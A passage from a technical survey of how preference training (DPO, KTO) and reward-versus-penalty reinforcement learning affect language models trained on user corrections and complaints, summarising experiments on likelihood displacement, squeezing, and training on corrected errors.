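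Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers. All of these responses became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they looked at the model's most likely next token at each point in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight rounds of training. This was faster than the rise for preferred answers when the model was trained to imitate them, which was from −130 to −90. The most likely token is not necessarily a good one, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift in probability is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

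DPO inherently tends to keep widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss can approach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Halving the rejected response's probability to 0.05 reduces the loss as much as doubling the preferred one's to 0.8, but it requires a change of only 0.05 rather than 0.4.

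Squeezing therefore makes training on old corrections riskier. If the assistant has stopped writing month-first dates since the user complained, further lowering the probability of the rejected list may strengthen whatever the assistant now does most often. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, also finds squeezing when the model already rates the rejected response far below the preferred one. *SPS* (2026) describes the effect for penalties in reinforcement learning.

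Even a fresh pair becomes stale if training continues for long enough, because the training itself makes the rejected response unlikely.

### What later work found

The experiments by Razin and colleagues date from 2024 and used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Later researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO lowering the probability of both responses. Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish such measurements, so it is unknown how often the problem occurs in those models.

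A fall in probability doesn't prove harm, though. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models at following instructions in general, which suggests that displacement is often benign. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), people wrote both responses in each pair. DPO increased the preferred responses' lead and made the exact human responses in the data less likely in every combination of model and dataset. But in models not first trained to imitate those responses, DPO made the output more similar to human responses in three of four cases. After imitation training, DPO made the output less similar to human responses in all four cases.

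There is also a mathematical reason to expect some fall, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and others. Suppose the preferred responses are typical of what the reference model writes, as they roughly are after imitation training. Then

average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ≤ 0,

where the average is over responses y drawn from the reference model. The average is zero only if the new model is identical to the reference. For example, if a model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each and training changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-probability of one rises by 0.59 and that of the other falls by 1.61. The average falls although the model still always gives a good answer. So a developer who sees the average log-probability of preferred responses decline should look at what the model now writes before concluding that the corrections have backfired.

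Researchers also disagree about what causes displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar to the preferred one, whereas in a larger dataset the updates from different pairs interfered with one another. It suggests this interference as a possible cause, though not the only one, since Razin and colleagues got displacement from a single pair. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as the same phenomenon and attributes it to updates against rejected responses in directions where the loss curves sharply. Distinguishing the two is useful in practice because displacement can occur when the two responses in a pair are similar, even if the rejected one is likely, while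 an unlikely rejected response can cause squeezing even if it is nothing like the preferred one.

Corrections can also worsen answers that were already good. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if training with DPO or closely related methods improves the poor answers, it must make some of the ideal ones worse. The loss is the same function of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers for every prompt, and moving away from the reference can nearly always lower it further, even where the reference was already right.

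### Changing the loss

Several remedies keep all the pairs and change what training does with them. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation used here is

loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − λ × max(0, −r⁺) ).

Here r⁺ is β times the logarithm of π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x), and r⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely under π as under π_ref.

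In the example with one shared hidden value, a penalty of λ = 1 is too weak, and training stops only when Yes has reached 0.51. With λ = 20, training stops with No at 0.80, Never at 0.12 and Yes at 0.08. The larger penalty keeps No from losing probability, but all the probability that Never lost still goes to Yes. A real model has many more ways to adjust, so the outcome may be better, but the formula does not control which other responses gain probability. Cho and colleagues similarly conclude that DPO-Positive is still strongly influenced by the rejected response and can still increase the probability of responses outside the data.

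*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes preference training of a Polish language model with DPO-Positive and says that the method beats DPO especially when the two responses differ by few edits. This fits user corrections well, but it is in some tension with the finding by Razin and colleagues that edit distance does not predict displacement. Only a comparison on real edits could resolve this.

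In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues weaken disapproval relative to approval by multiplying the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a number below one. This is the nearest equivalent in pair data to raising the praise-to-reprimand ratio. In experiments with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, it made the preferred responses more likely than DPO did, and the resulting models did better on a chat benchmark and in direct comparisons. However, they separated preferred from rejected responses less reliably. Yang and colleagues recommend a multiplier close to one, which gives much of the benefit with little loss of reliability. Their results support slightly less disapproval but give no reason to remove it.

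A developer can also add approval by training the model to imitate the preferred response at the same time:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(y⁺ | x).

Choosing α is difficult. Cho and colleagues calculate that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the imitation term raises the probability of the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does. The DPO term also weakens once the model separates the two responses well, while the imitation term keeps its weight. With α at 0.1 or less, their loss plots look much like those of plain DPO. With a large α, the model in effect learns to copy the correction, including any faults the user left in it.

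In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering by CHES score increased refusals more. This favours filtering when a developer has pairs to spare. For corrections, filtering could remove too much data, because the filter that worked discarded at least 85% of the pairs, and the model would represent the two answers in most edited pairs similarly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes keeping such pairs as noisy evidence of which direction is better, without training directly on the gap between the two answers.

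### Keeping the rejected answer likely

Other remedies address squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely, on the grounds that pushing further teaches the model little and mainly moves probability elsewhere. Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the new model's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, which limits how much suppressing the response can reduce the loss.

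On-policy pairs help for the same reason. If the current model wrote the rejected answer, that answer is probably still fairly likely, and making it less likely frees probability for other answers. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation of why on-policy preference training often works better than training on old data.

Sampling fresh pairs from the model about to be trained doesn't stop the two answers from being too similar, and may make them more so. Razin and colleagues sampled both answers this way in the refusal experiment, and Llama's refusals still fell by more than half. A model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals when sampled twice. The older, more varied answers that people had labelled were less likely to cause this problem.

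User corrections fall somewhere between these cases. If the developer trains soon after the complaint, the assistant has only recently written the rejected answer, which should reduce squeezing. The corrected answer comes from a person or from a second model that rewrote the original, and the assistant may have been unlikely to write it. Training sooner does not make the two answers any less similar.

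To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland first trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. The first step reinforces the answers that DPO is meant to suppress. It is intended to make them likely enough that pushing them down does less harm elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland compared the resulting model with one that had first imitated only the preferred responses, using ChatGPT and Claude 3 as judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had imitated both.

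| Rounds of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra imitation had made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected, but the model was better afterwards. The size of the improvement differs considerably between the two judges, both of which are language models.

### Pairs that people made by editing

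Few experiments use pairs that people produced by correcting a model's text. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) paired machine translations with versions corrected by human editors. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on about 7,000 of these pairs for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, calculated without reference translations. Higher scores are better.

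| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Imitating the edited translations | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO on the pairs | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Imitation and IPO together | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Imitation, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Imitation, then both together | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Training on the pairs alone worked about as well as imitation for German, which the model could already translate well, but much worse for Russian. The untrained model often translated the instruction instead of the text, and a pair of two competent translations doesn't show that this is an error. Berger and colleagues explain that preference training reorders responses the model can already produce. If both responses in a pair are unlikely, training can improve their order while leaving both unlikely.

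The editors of the Russian data also left 5,263 of the 9,290 machine translations unchanged. The gap between two identical translations is always zero, so more than half of the data gave IPO no training signal. Imitation could still use these translations, which the editors had in effect approved. A developer who keeps only the answers that users changed discards the same kind of approval.

In both languages, the best result came from imitating the edited translations first and then training on the pairs. This can be consistent with Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer imitation training makes the probabilities of both responses fall more later, though the two results seem to conflict. A response that imitation has made much more probable has further to fall, but it may still end up more probable than it would have been without imitation. Berger and colleagues' scores also measure the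 quality of the final translations, which can improve while the probability of the editors' exact wording declines.

Combining the two kinds of training also helped in more recent experiments. Misra and colleagues trained writing assistants on edits in several ways, including imitation, preference pairs and a sum of both losses. During use, a program usually chose the model that had needed the least editing so far, but occasionally tried the others. This did better than relying on one kind of feedback, and it could adapt when new users edited differently from those who had supplied the training data. However, the users were simulated, with hidden preferences that the assistant had to infer. The experiments measured success by the total amount of editing these users still did. That total includes edits for every remaining fault, so it can't show whether the particular faults that users had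 corrected became rarer.

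## Rewarded and penalised samples in reinforcement learning of language models

Most complaints come without a corrected answer, so a developer can't turn them directly into preference pairs. They can still serve as penalties in policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning. A developer can train on positive rewards alone, penalties alone or any mixture, and so directly test the effect of the ratio of approval to disapproval.

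### Why the ratio can have no effect on average

Suppose a model gives answer A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and only B is right. Each answer again has its own score. If the samples come from the current model, the policy-gradient rule changes each score on average by

change in score = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward),

multiplied by the size of the training step. The table applies this with a step size of 1, and also shows the effect of penalising one sample.

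| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average change if B earns +1 | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Average change if A and C earn −1 | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Change after one penalised sample of A | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Change after one penalised sample of C | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |

If B gets +1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.3, and A's score changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15. If A and C get −1 and B gets 0, the average reward is −0.7, and A's score changes by 0.5 × (−1 + 0.7) = −0.15. The two changes are equal because the second set of rewards is the first set minus 1, and subtracting a constant lowers the average by as much as it lowers each reward. So rewarding only right answers gives the model the same average update as penalising only wrong ones.

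By the same formula, an answer can become more frequent even if it is always penalised. Suppose A receives −1, C receives −0.2 and B receives nothing. The average reward is −0.54, so C's score rises by 0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.54), or about 0.07. Without its penalty it would have risen by 0.10. C's penalty slows its rise, but the much larger penalty for A moves probability away from A, and some of it goes to C.

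### What a single penalty does

As in the squeezing effect, penalising a single sample of A raises the scores of B and C in proportion to their probabilities, so C, which is also wrong, rises from 0.20 to 0.26. Penalising a sample of C is worse because it raises A, the most common error, from 0.50 to 0.62 and leaves B almost unchanged.

Over many samples these side effects cancel, because the model gives answer A more often than C, so A receives more penalties. A's average change is 0.5 × (−0.50) + 0.2 × 0.50 = −0.15, as in the table. With few samples they may not cancel. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, there is a 92% chance that all eight samples in a batch of eight are wrong. Rewards then produce no update, while penalties make the model less likely to repeat whatever it wrote.

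Rewards and penalties also have unequal effects when the data is old. Suppose the model has improved since the developer collected its answers, and now gives A and C a probability of 0.1 each and B 0.8. With fresh samples, rewards and penalties would each raise B's score by 0.16 on average. With the old samples, rewarding B raises its score by only 0.06, while penalising A and C raises it by 0.56. Half of the stored answers are A, so the penalties remain strong even though the model now seldom makes that error.

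*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard remedy: multiply each old sample's update by the answer's current probability divided by its old probability. Samples of A are then weighted by 0.2, B by 2.7 and C by 0.5, which restores the equality. In practice, training programs limit these factors because a few samples with large factors could dominate an update.

Weighting rewards and penalties differently matters when some answers get neither. If every answer gets one or the other, changing the weights changes only the size of the average update for that question. Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and users complain about A, praise B and ignore C. With weights of +1 for praise and −1 for complaints, the average reward is −0.2, so C, at zero, is above average and becomes more likely. C becomes less likely only if praise counts for more than 1.67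 times as much as a complaint. Errors that nobody comments on can therefore become more common when most feedback is complaints.

### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program gave +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers trained one copy only on the right answers, another only on the wrong ones, and others on both with PPO or GRPO, two standard algorithms. They trained a last copy on both but gave rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties.

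The table shows the percentage of test problems that each copy solved in one try and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 tries. MATH is a general test, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
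| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewards at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone reduced wrong first tries on MATH from 36.8% to 24.3%, so they worked as punishment even though they never showed the model a right answer. Penalties can't supply an answer that the model would never give, but before this training, the model already solved 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. When a penalty made a wrong answer less likely, the right answer was therefore nearly always among the alternatives that became more likely.

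The AIME figures for 256 tries are less reliable than they look, because the competition has 30 problems and the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% is only three of them.

Rewards and penalties have the same average effect on fresh samples, so the results in the table must have another explanation, and chance in sampling is probably part of it. Suppose a problem has two right solutions, each with a probability of 0.5, and the model never makes a mistake. Training on penalties then changes nothing. Training on rewards raises the probability of whichever solution the model writes, from 0.50 to 0.73 after a single step of size 1. The model will then probably write that solution again and earn another reward for it, so it can drift towards a single solution even though the average update is zero at the start.

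That would explain why the copy trained on rewards improved on first tries but did worse over 256 tries, where variety helps. Zhu and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly under rewards and stayed close to its original level under penalties. They also note that penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

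Zhu and colleagues point to another advantage. A penalty applies to every token in a wrong answer, including the ones that are fine, but it changes each token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.99, such as the next word in a fixed phrase, gets a change of 0.01, compared with 0.50 for a token the model was unsure about. This protects basic grammar, but it must also protect confident mistakes, since the size of the change doesn't depend on whether the token is right.

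The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without long reasoning first. With reasoning, it solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first try. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the mode without reasoning. Penalties alone raised the score in this mode to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while rewards alone brought no improvement. Rewards can only strengthen what the model already writes in that mode, and its usual answers there were weaker than those it gave after reasoning.

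Penalties alone worked at first, but performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. This decline did not occur in the copy of the model that also received small rewards.

### How much the wrong answers add

Chen and colleagues started from the opposite end, with a method that lets a model imitate its own right answers and discards the wrong ones. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), keeps the wrong answers and learns from them indirectly. It relies on the fact that the old model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

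π_old = q × π_right + (1 − q) × π_wrong.

Here q is the share of right answers to the question, π_right is the probability distribution over the right answers, and π_wrong is the distribution over the wrong ones. The developer knows π_old and can estimate q from the samples, so any guess about π_right implies a guess about π_wrong. NFT trains a single model as π_right and adjusts it until the implied π_wrong fits the wrong answers.

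In the example with A, B and C, q is 0.3. If the new model lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.4, the implied probability of A among the wrong answers is (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.7, or 0.54, up from 0.5. This fits the data better because A makes up 71% of the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the wrong answers alone recovers π_right exactly.

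NFT was tested on two Qwen models with the same kind of automatic check. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Imitating right answers only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

For the larger model, Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total gain to right answers and 20% to wrong ones, but this split depends on which kind comes first. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, rewards alone produced 81% of PPO's gain on first attempts at MATH, and penalties alone produced 93%. The effects of the two kinds of feedback overlap so much that the gain cannot be divided into separate shares for each.

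NFT and GRPO make the same update when the samples come from the current model, and differ only in how they treat samples from earlier versions of it. With a common setting, GRPO stops penalising a token once its probability falls below 80% of its value when sampled, whereas NFT weakens the penalty gradually. If half of the sampled answers were right, NFT gives a token from a wrong answer 0.83 of the full penalty when its probability is 80% of the original value, and 0.67 when it is 50%.

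Conversely, the formula doubles the penalty for a wrong token whose probability has risen by half. Chen and colleagues found that, even with an accurate check, penalising such tokens very heavily made the model worse, so they capped the penalty at its ordinary strength.

### Models that needed both

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, questioned whether penalties alone would work beyond the models Zhu and colleagues had used. They repeated the comparison for 300 training steps on harder mathematics problems, using three models: the same Qwen mathematics model, the general model Qwen3-8B-Base, and a model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

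| Model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guessed answers without working them out | Drifted into garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Became worse | Became worse |

Qwen3-8B-Base failed even though both kinds of feedback were accurate. A correct guess earns the same reward as a careful answer, so rewards reinforced guessing. Penalties made the model's usual tokens less likely, and with nothing to reinforce the good ones, some of the probability shifted to nonsensical tokens. This is the second outcome described at the start, in which a correction makes one unwanted behaviour rarer and another more common.

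Training on rewards made answers shorter and lowered entropy, while training on penalties made answers longer and kept entropy higher. In the DeepSeek model, training on penalties raised the reward on training problems less than training on rewards did, but gave better results on held-out problems. This is presumably because the penalised copy had adapted less to the particular solutions in its training data. Both copies still ended up worse on held-out problems than the model was before training.

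Tang and colleagues then trained the Qwen mathematics model on both rewarded and penalised samples, multiplying the weight of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Runs with the same ratio of weights behaved alike, so doubling the weight of rewarded samples had much the same effect as halving the weight of penalised ones. This is expected because AdamW, the algorithm that set the size of the updates, largely cancels any overall scaling. The model did best on held-out problems when rewarded samples had half the weight of penalised ones.

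GRPO and DAPO weight each answer by comparing it with the others to the same question. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. By default, then, the total positive weight for a question equals the total negative weight, whatever the ratio of right to wrong answers. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the question has no effect.

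A weighted mixture also did slightly better than equal weights in a wider comparison. Tang and colleagues gave rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed, and tested three models on five benchmarks. Each model's average score was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than with DAPO. For every method, they reported the version of the model that scored best on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

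Changing the weights of particular tokens produced larger gains. A3PO initially doubles the weight of the least likely fifth of tokens in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong answers. The first change reinforces good choices that the model seldom makes, and the second discourages errors it makes with confidence. The extra weight falls to zero over 200 training steps. A3PO scored 3.3 to 4.6 points above DAPO.

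On Qwen3-8B-Base, keeping the extra weight on penalised samples throughout training lowered the average on three mathematics tests from 53.2 to 51.8. Tang and colleagues link this drop to slight differences between the probabilities calculated by the program that writes the answers and the program that trains the model. Heavier penalties widen these differences, so samples that should be fresh behave a little like old data. The best weight for penalised samples can therefore depend on how far training has progressed.

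### Questions without a right answer

The checks in these experiments compare a final answer with a known solution. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of medical questions that can have many good replies. RJUA contains urology cases, and CMD contains questions from several medical departments. Four automatic measures, including a language model that judged the reasoning, scored four replies to each question. Replies that scored at or above the group's average counted as positive and the rest as negative, so a poor reply could count as positive if the others were worse.

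On CMD, the two kinds of feedback improved different things.

| Training on CMD | Word overlap with reference reply | Similarity in meaning | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equal weights | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| Positive only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Negative only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

Training on approval alone scored best on the language model's rating, but disapproval alone did best when replies were compared with reference replies. Doctors and patients did not rate the replies, so the experiment can't show which training method they would have preferred.

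As in mathematics, negative feedback made replies longer and positive feedback made them shorter. The formula may contribute to this because it divides the update for each reply by the reply's length, so a bad reply of 1,000 tokens is penalised half as much per token as one of 500. Training on penalties alone therefore favours long bad replies over short ones.

Zeng and colleagues found that the best fixed ratio of positive to negative weight on RJUA was one to five, but the evidence for this exact ratio is weak. On CMD, similarity in meaning was 0.754 with weights of 0.2 and 1 but 0.793 with weights of 1 and 5, although the ratio is the same. On RJUA, a positive weight of 0.05 did clearly worse than both 0.1 and no positive feedback. These differences look more like variation between training runs than a smooth effect of the ratio.

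EAPO, their own method, changes the ratio during training:

positive weight = 0.2 × current entropy / entropy at the start,

with limits of 0 and 2, while the negative weight stays at 1. If entropy halves, the ratio goes from 1:5 to 1:10, which counteracts the narrowing that approval causes. If entropy rises, approval counts for more and steadies the model.

EAPO's average score across the comparisons with reference replies was 0.664 on RJUA, slightly below the 0.672 of the best fixed weights. On CMD it scored 0.516, slightly below the 0.521 of negative feedback alone. However, its results depended less on the starting weight, which might help a developer who can do only a few trial runs. On RJUA, word overlap varied by 0.011 across three starting weights with EAPO and by 0.074 with fixed weights.

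The results again depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RJUA, negative feedback alone gave a word overlap of 0.246, compared with 0.323 for equal weights and 0.341 for EAPO.

### Weighting separate approvals and complaints

The methods so far need several fresh answers to each question. A deployed assistant usually has one stored answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data and named it after Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it:

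loss for an approved answer = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))],

loss for a disapproved answer = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))].

As in DPO, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. z is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference in general, so an approved answer has to gain more than that to count as an improvement. λ_D is the weight on desirable answers, and λ_U is the weight on undesirable ones.

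If n_D and n_U are the numbers of approved and disapproved answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) is between 1 and 1.5.

With one approval for every ten disapprovals, each approval should count 10 to 15 times as much as a disapproval. With the ratio of about 1 to 21 that Jin and colleagues found in WildChat, it would count 21 to 32 times as much. This weighting in effect makes up for the shortage of approvals from users. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving disapprovals the larger total weight instead.

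"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested whether KTO depends on data from preference pairs by discarding 90% of the approved answers in a dataset, which left most disapproved answers without a partner. The weight of the remaining approved answers was raised to 13.33, following the rule for correcting imbalance. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. So a shortage of approved answers did little harm once the weights compensated for it.

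They also varied λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1 and using equal numbers of both kinds of sample. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weight of approval (λ_D) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.0 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| BBH | 30.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

Equal totals were best on both tests. A weight of 1.33 is within the recommended range but lowered the BBH score by 7 points, so the rule is at most a starting point.

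In the reinforcement-learning experiments, training worked best when penalised samples had about twice the total weight of rewarded ones in one case and five times in another. Whether the answers are newly generated or stored could explain the difference. If the model generates new answers after each update, any answer that replaces a penalised one can itself be penalised in the next round. In a fixed set of stored answers, only the rewarded ones indicate which answers should become more likely.

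KTO also has some protection against old complaints, because an answer's effect on training fades as the answer becomes much less likely than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, a disapproved 100-token answer has under 3% of its original influence once each token has become about 40% less likely. DPO lacks this protection for an individual response because its update depends on the gap between two responses.

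### Feedback from people is noisier

Findings from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems may not apply to people's complaints, because a program that checks a calculation is seldom wrong, while people press the wrong button, overlook errors and disagree with one another.

Random feedback errors do limited damage on average. If right answers should score +1 and wrong ones −1, but 20% of each get the opposite score, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 2 to 1.2. The average update keeps its direction but is 40% smaller. Errors do more harm when approvals are rare and heavily weighted, because one accidental approval could then outweigh 20 justified complaints.

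KTO's updates shrink for extreme cases, so the model learns little from an approved answer to which it assigns a very low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when the approval was a mistake, but acknowledge that it may also keep the model from learning answers that are correct but hard to learn.

Disagreement between raters is a separate problem. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B and 40% prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can still give B the higher probability if the reference model favoured B strongly enough. B must have been more than 1.5 times as likely as A with β = 1, and more than about 58 times as likely with β = 0.1. KTO's update moves towards the majority's choice, but they prove this only for equal weights on approved and rejected answers, which a developer with few approvals would not use.

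Systematic mistakes in feedback can reverse the effect of a correction. In the earlier example, the model gives A half the time, the right answer B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Suppose A is wrong but pleasant to read, so users complain about it only 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the blunter B and 100% for C. If each complaint counts −1, the average reward is −0.53. A's score then rises by 0.12 and B's falls by 0.02, so the model gives A more often even though users never praised it.

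## Training text in which an error is followed by its correction

A developer can also train on whole conversations in which the assistant makes a mistake, the user complains, and the assistant corrects it in a way the user accepts. The model may then learn to avoid the mistake, or to make it and then correct it.

In the simplest method, imitation, training raises the probability of each token given the text before it. Developers usually leave out the user's words, because the model shouldn't learn to write those. The faulty answer is the assistant's own writing, however, so it counts unless the developer removes it from the loss:

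loss = − sum over all tokens of [ m × log π(token | all earlier text) ].

The number m is 1 for a token that the model should learn to write and 0 for a masked token. A masked token stays in the text and influences the prediction of later tokens, but training doesn't make the model more likely to write that token.

Suppose an assistant puts the month first in 60% of its lists, and the developer trains it only on conversations in which users complained about this. The first list in each of these conversations has the month first. Unless the developer masks these first lists, the assistant learns to imitate them, and its share of month-first lists rises from 60% towards 100%. The assistant also learns to write a good list after a complaint, but a new user's first list comes before any complaint.

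If the developer masks the first list, training only makes the good list more likely after a faulty list and a complaint. First answers may still change, because the same parameters produce both answers, but the loss does not include them. To train the first answer directly, the developer has to put the corrected list straight after the request and leave out the faulty one.

### Errors inserted into mathematics problems

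Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether training on text full of corrected errors causes a model to make more errors. They used a program that generates school-style word problems with step-by-step solutions. Each step names a quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, and then calculates it. The most common mistake on these problems is to name a quantity before calculating the numbers it depends on.

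The researchers inserted such mistakes at random. Each wrong start names a quantity that can't be calculated yet and is immediately followed by a marker that means "go back". The next start may be wrong too, with the same probability, so at a rate of 0.5, half of all starts are wrong. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text, so models with more errors in their text saw fewer problems.

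The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The hard problems need 23 operations, while the problems in the corresponding training text need at most 15.

| Share of wrong starts | All tests | All tests, errors masked | Hard problems | Hard problems, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | | 78.3 | |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

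More errors gave better results over this range, and masking them made little difference to accuracy.

The models also made far fewer wrong starts than their training text contained. At a rate of 0.2, the text has one wrong start for every four right ones, so a model that matched this ratio would go back three times in a 12-step solution. The models went back fewer than 0.3 times per solution on average, even on long problems. A model mostly writes the most probable continuation, and at this rate a right start has a probability of 80%.

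Each right start can remain more probable than any wrong one even at an error rate of 0.5. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a step has two right options and eight wrong ones, so at that rate each right option has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%.

At a rate of 0.5, though, the models went back two to four times per problem, less often if the errors had been masked. The model trained on error-free text solved 78% of the hard problems. It had no way to go back, so its correct solutions presumably contained no wrong starts. Training on a large share of corrected errors therefore seems to have made the sequence of error and repair more common while improving the final answers. There is little sign of this at a rate of 0.2.

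A model is more likely to copy the errors that users correct, because those errors are not random. An assistant that gets dates wrong usually gets them wrong in the same way. If its first answer uses month-first dates in most of the training conversations, they will be the most probable first answer after training. Masking could then matter much more than it did here.

### Adding the corrections later

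Developers usually start with a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained only on error-free solutions. They used LoRA, which needs less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones.

With the smallest LoRA setting and a rate of 0.2, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2%. Masking the errors prevented most of that loss, and accuracy fell only to 90.5%. Larger LoRA settings did better but never got above 93%. Training all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%, using as much correction text as the model had originally seen of error-free text. So the same corrections that helped a new model could lower the accuracy of an existing one.

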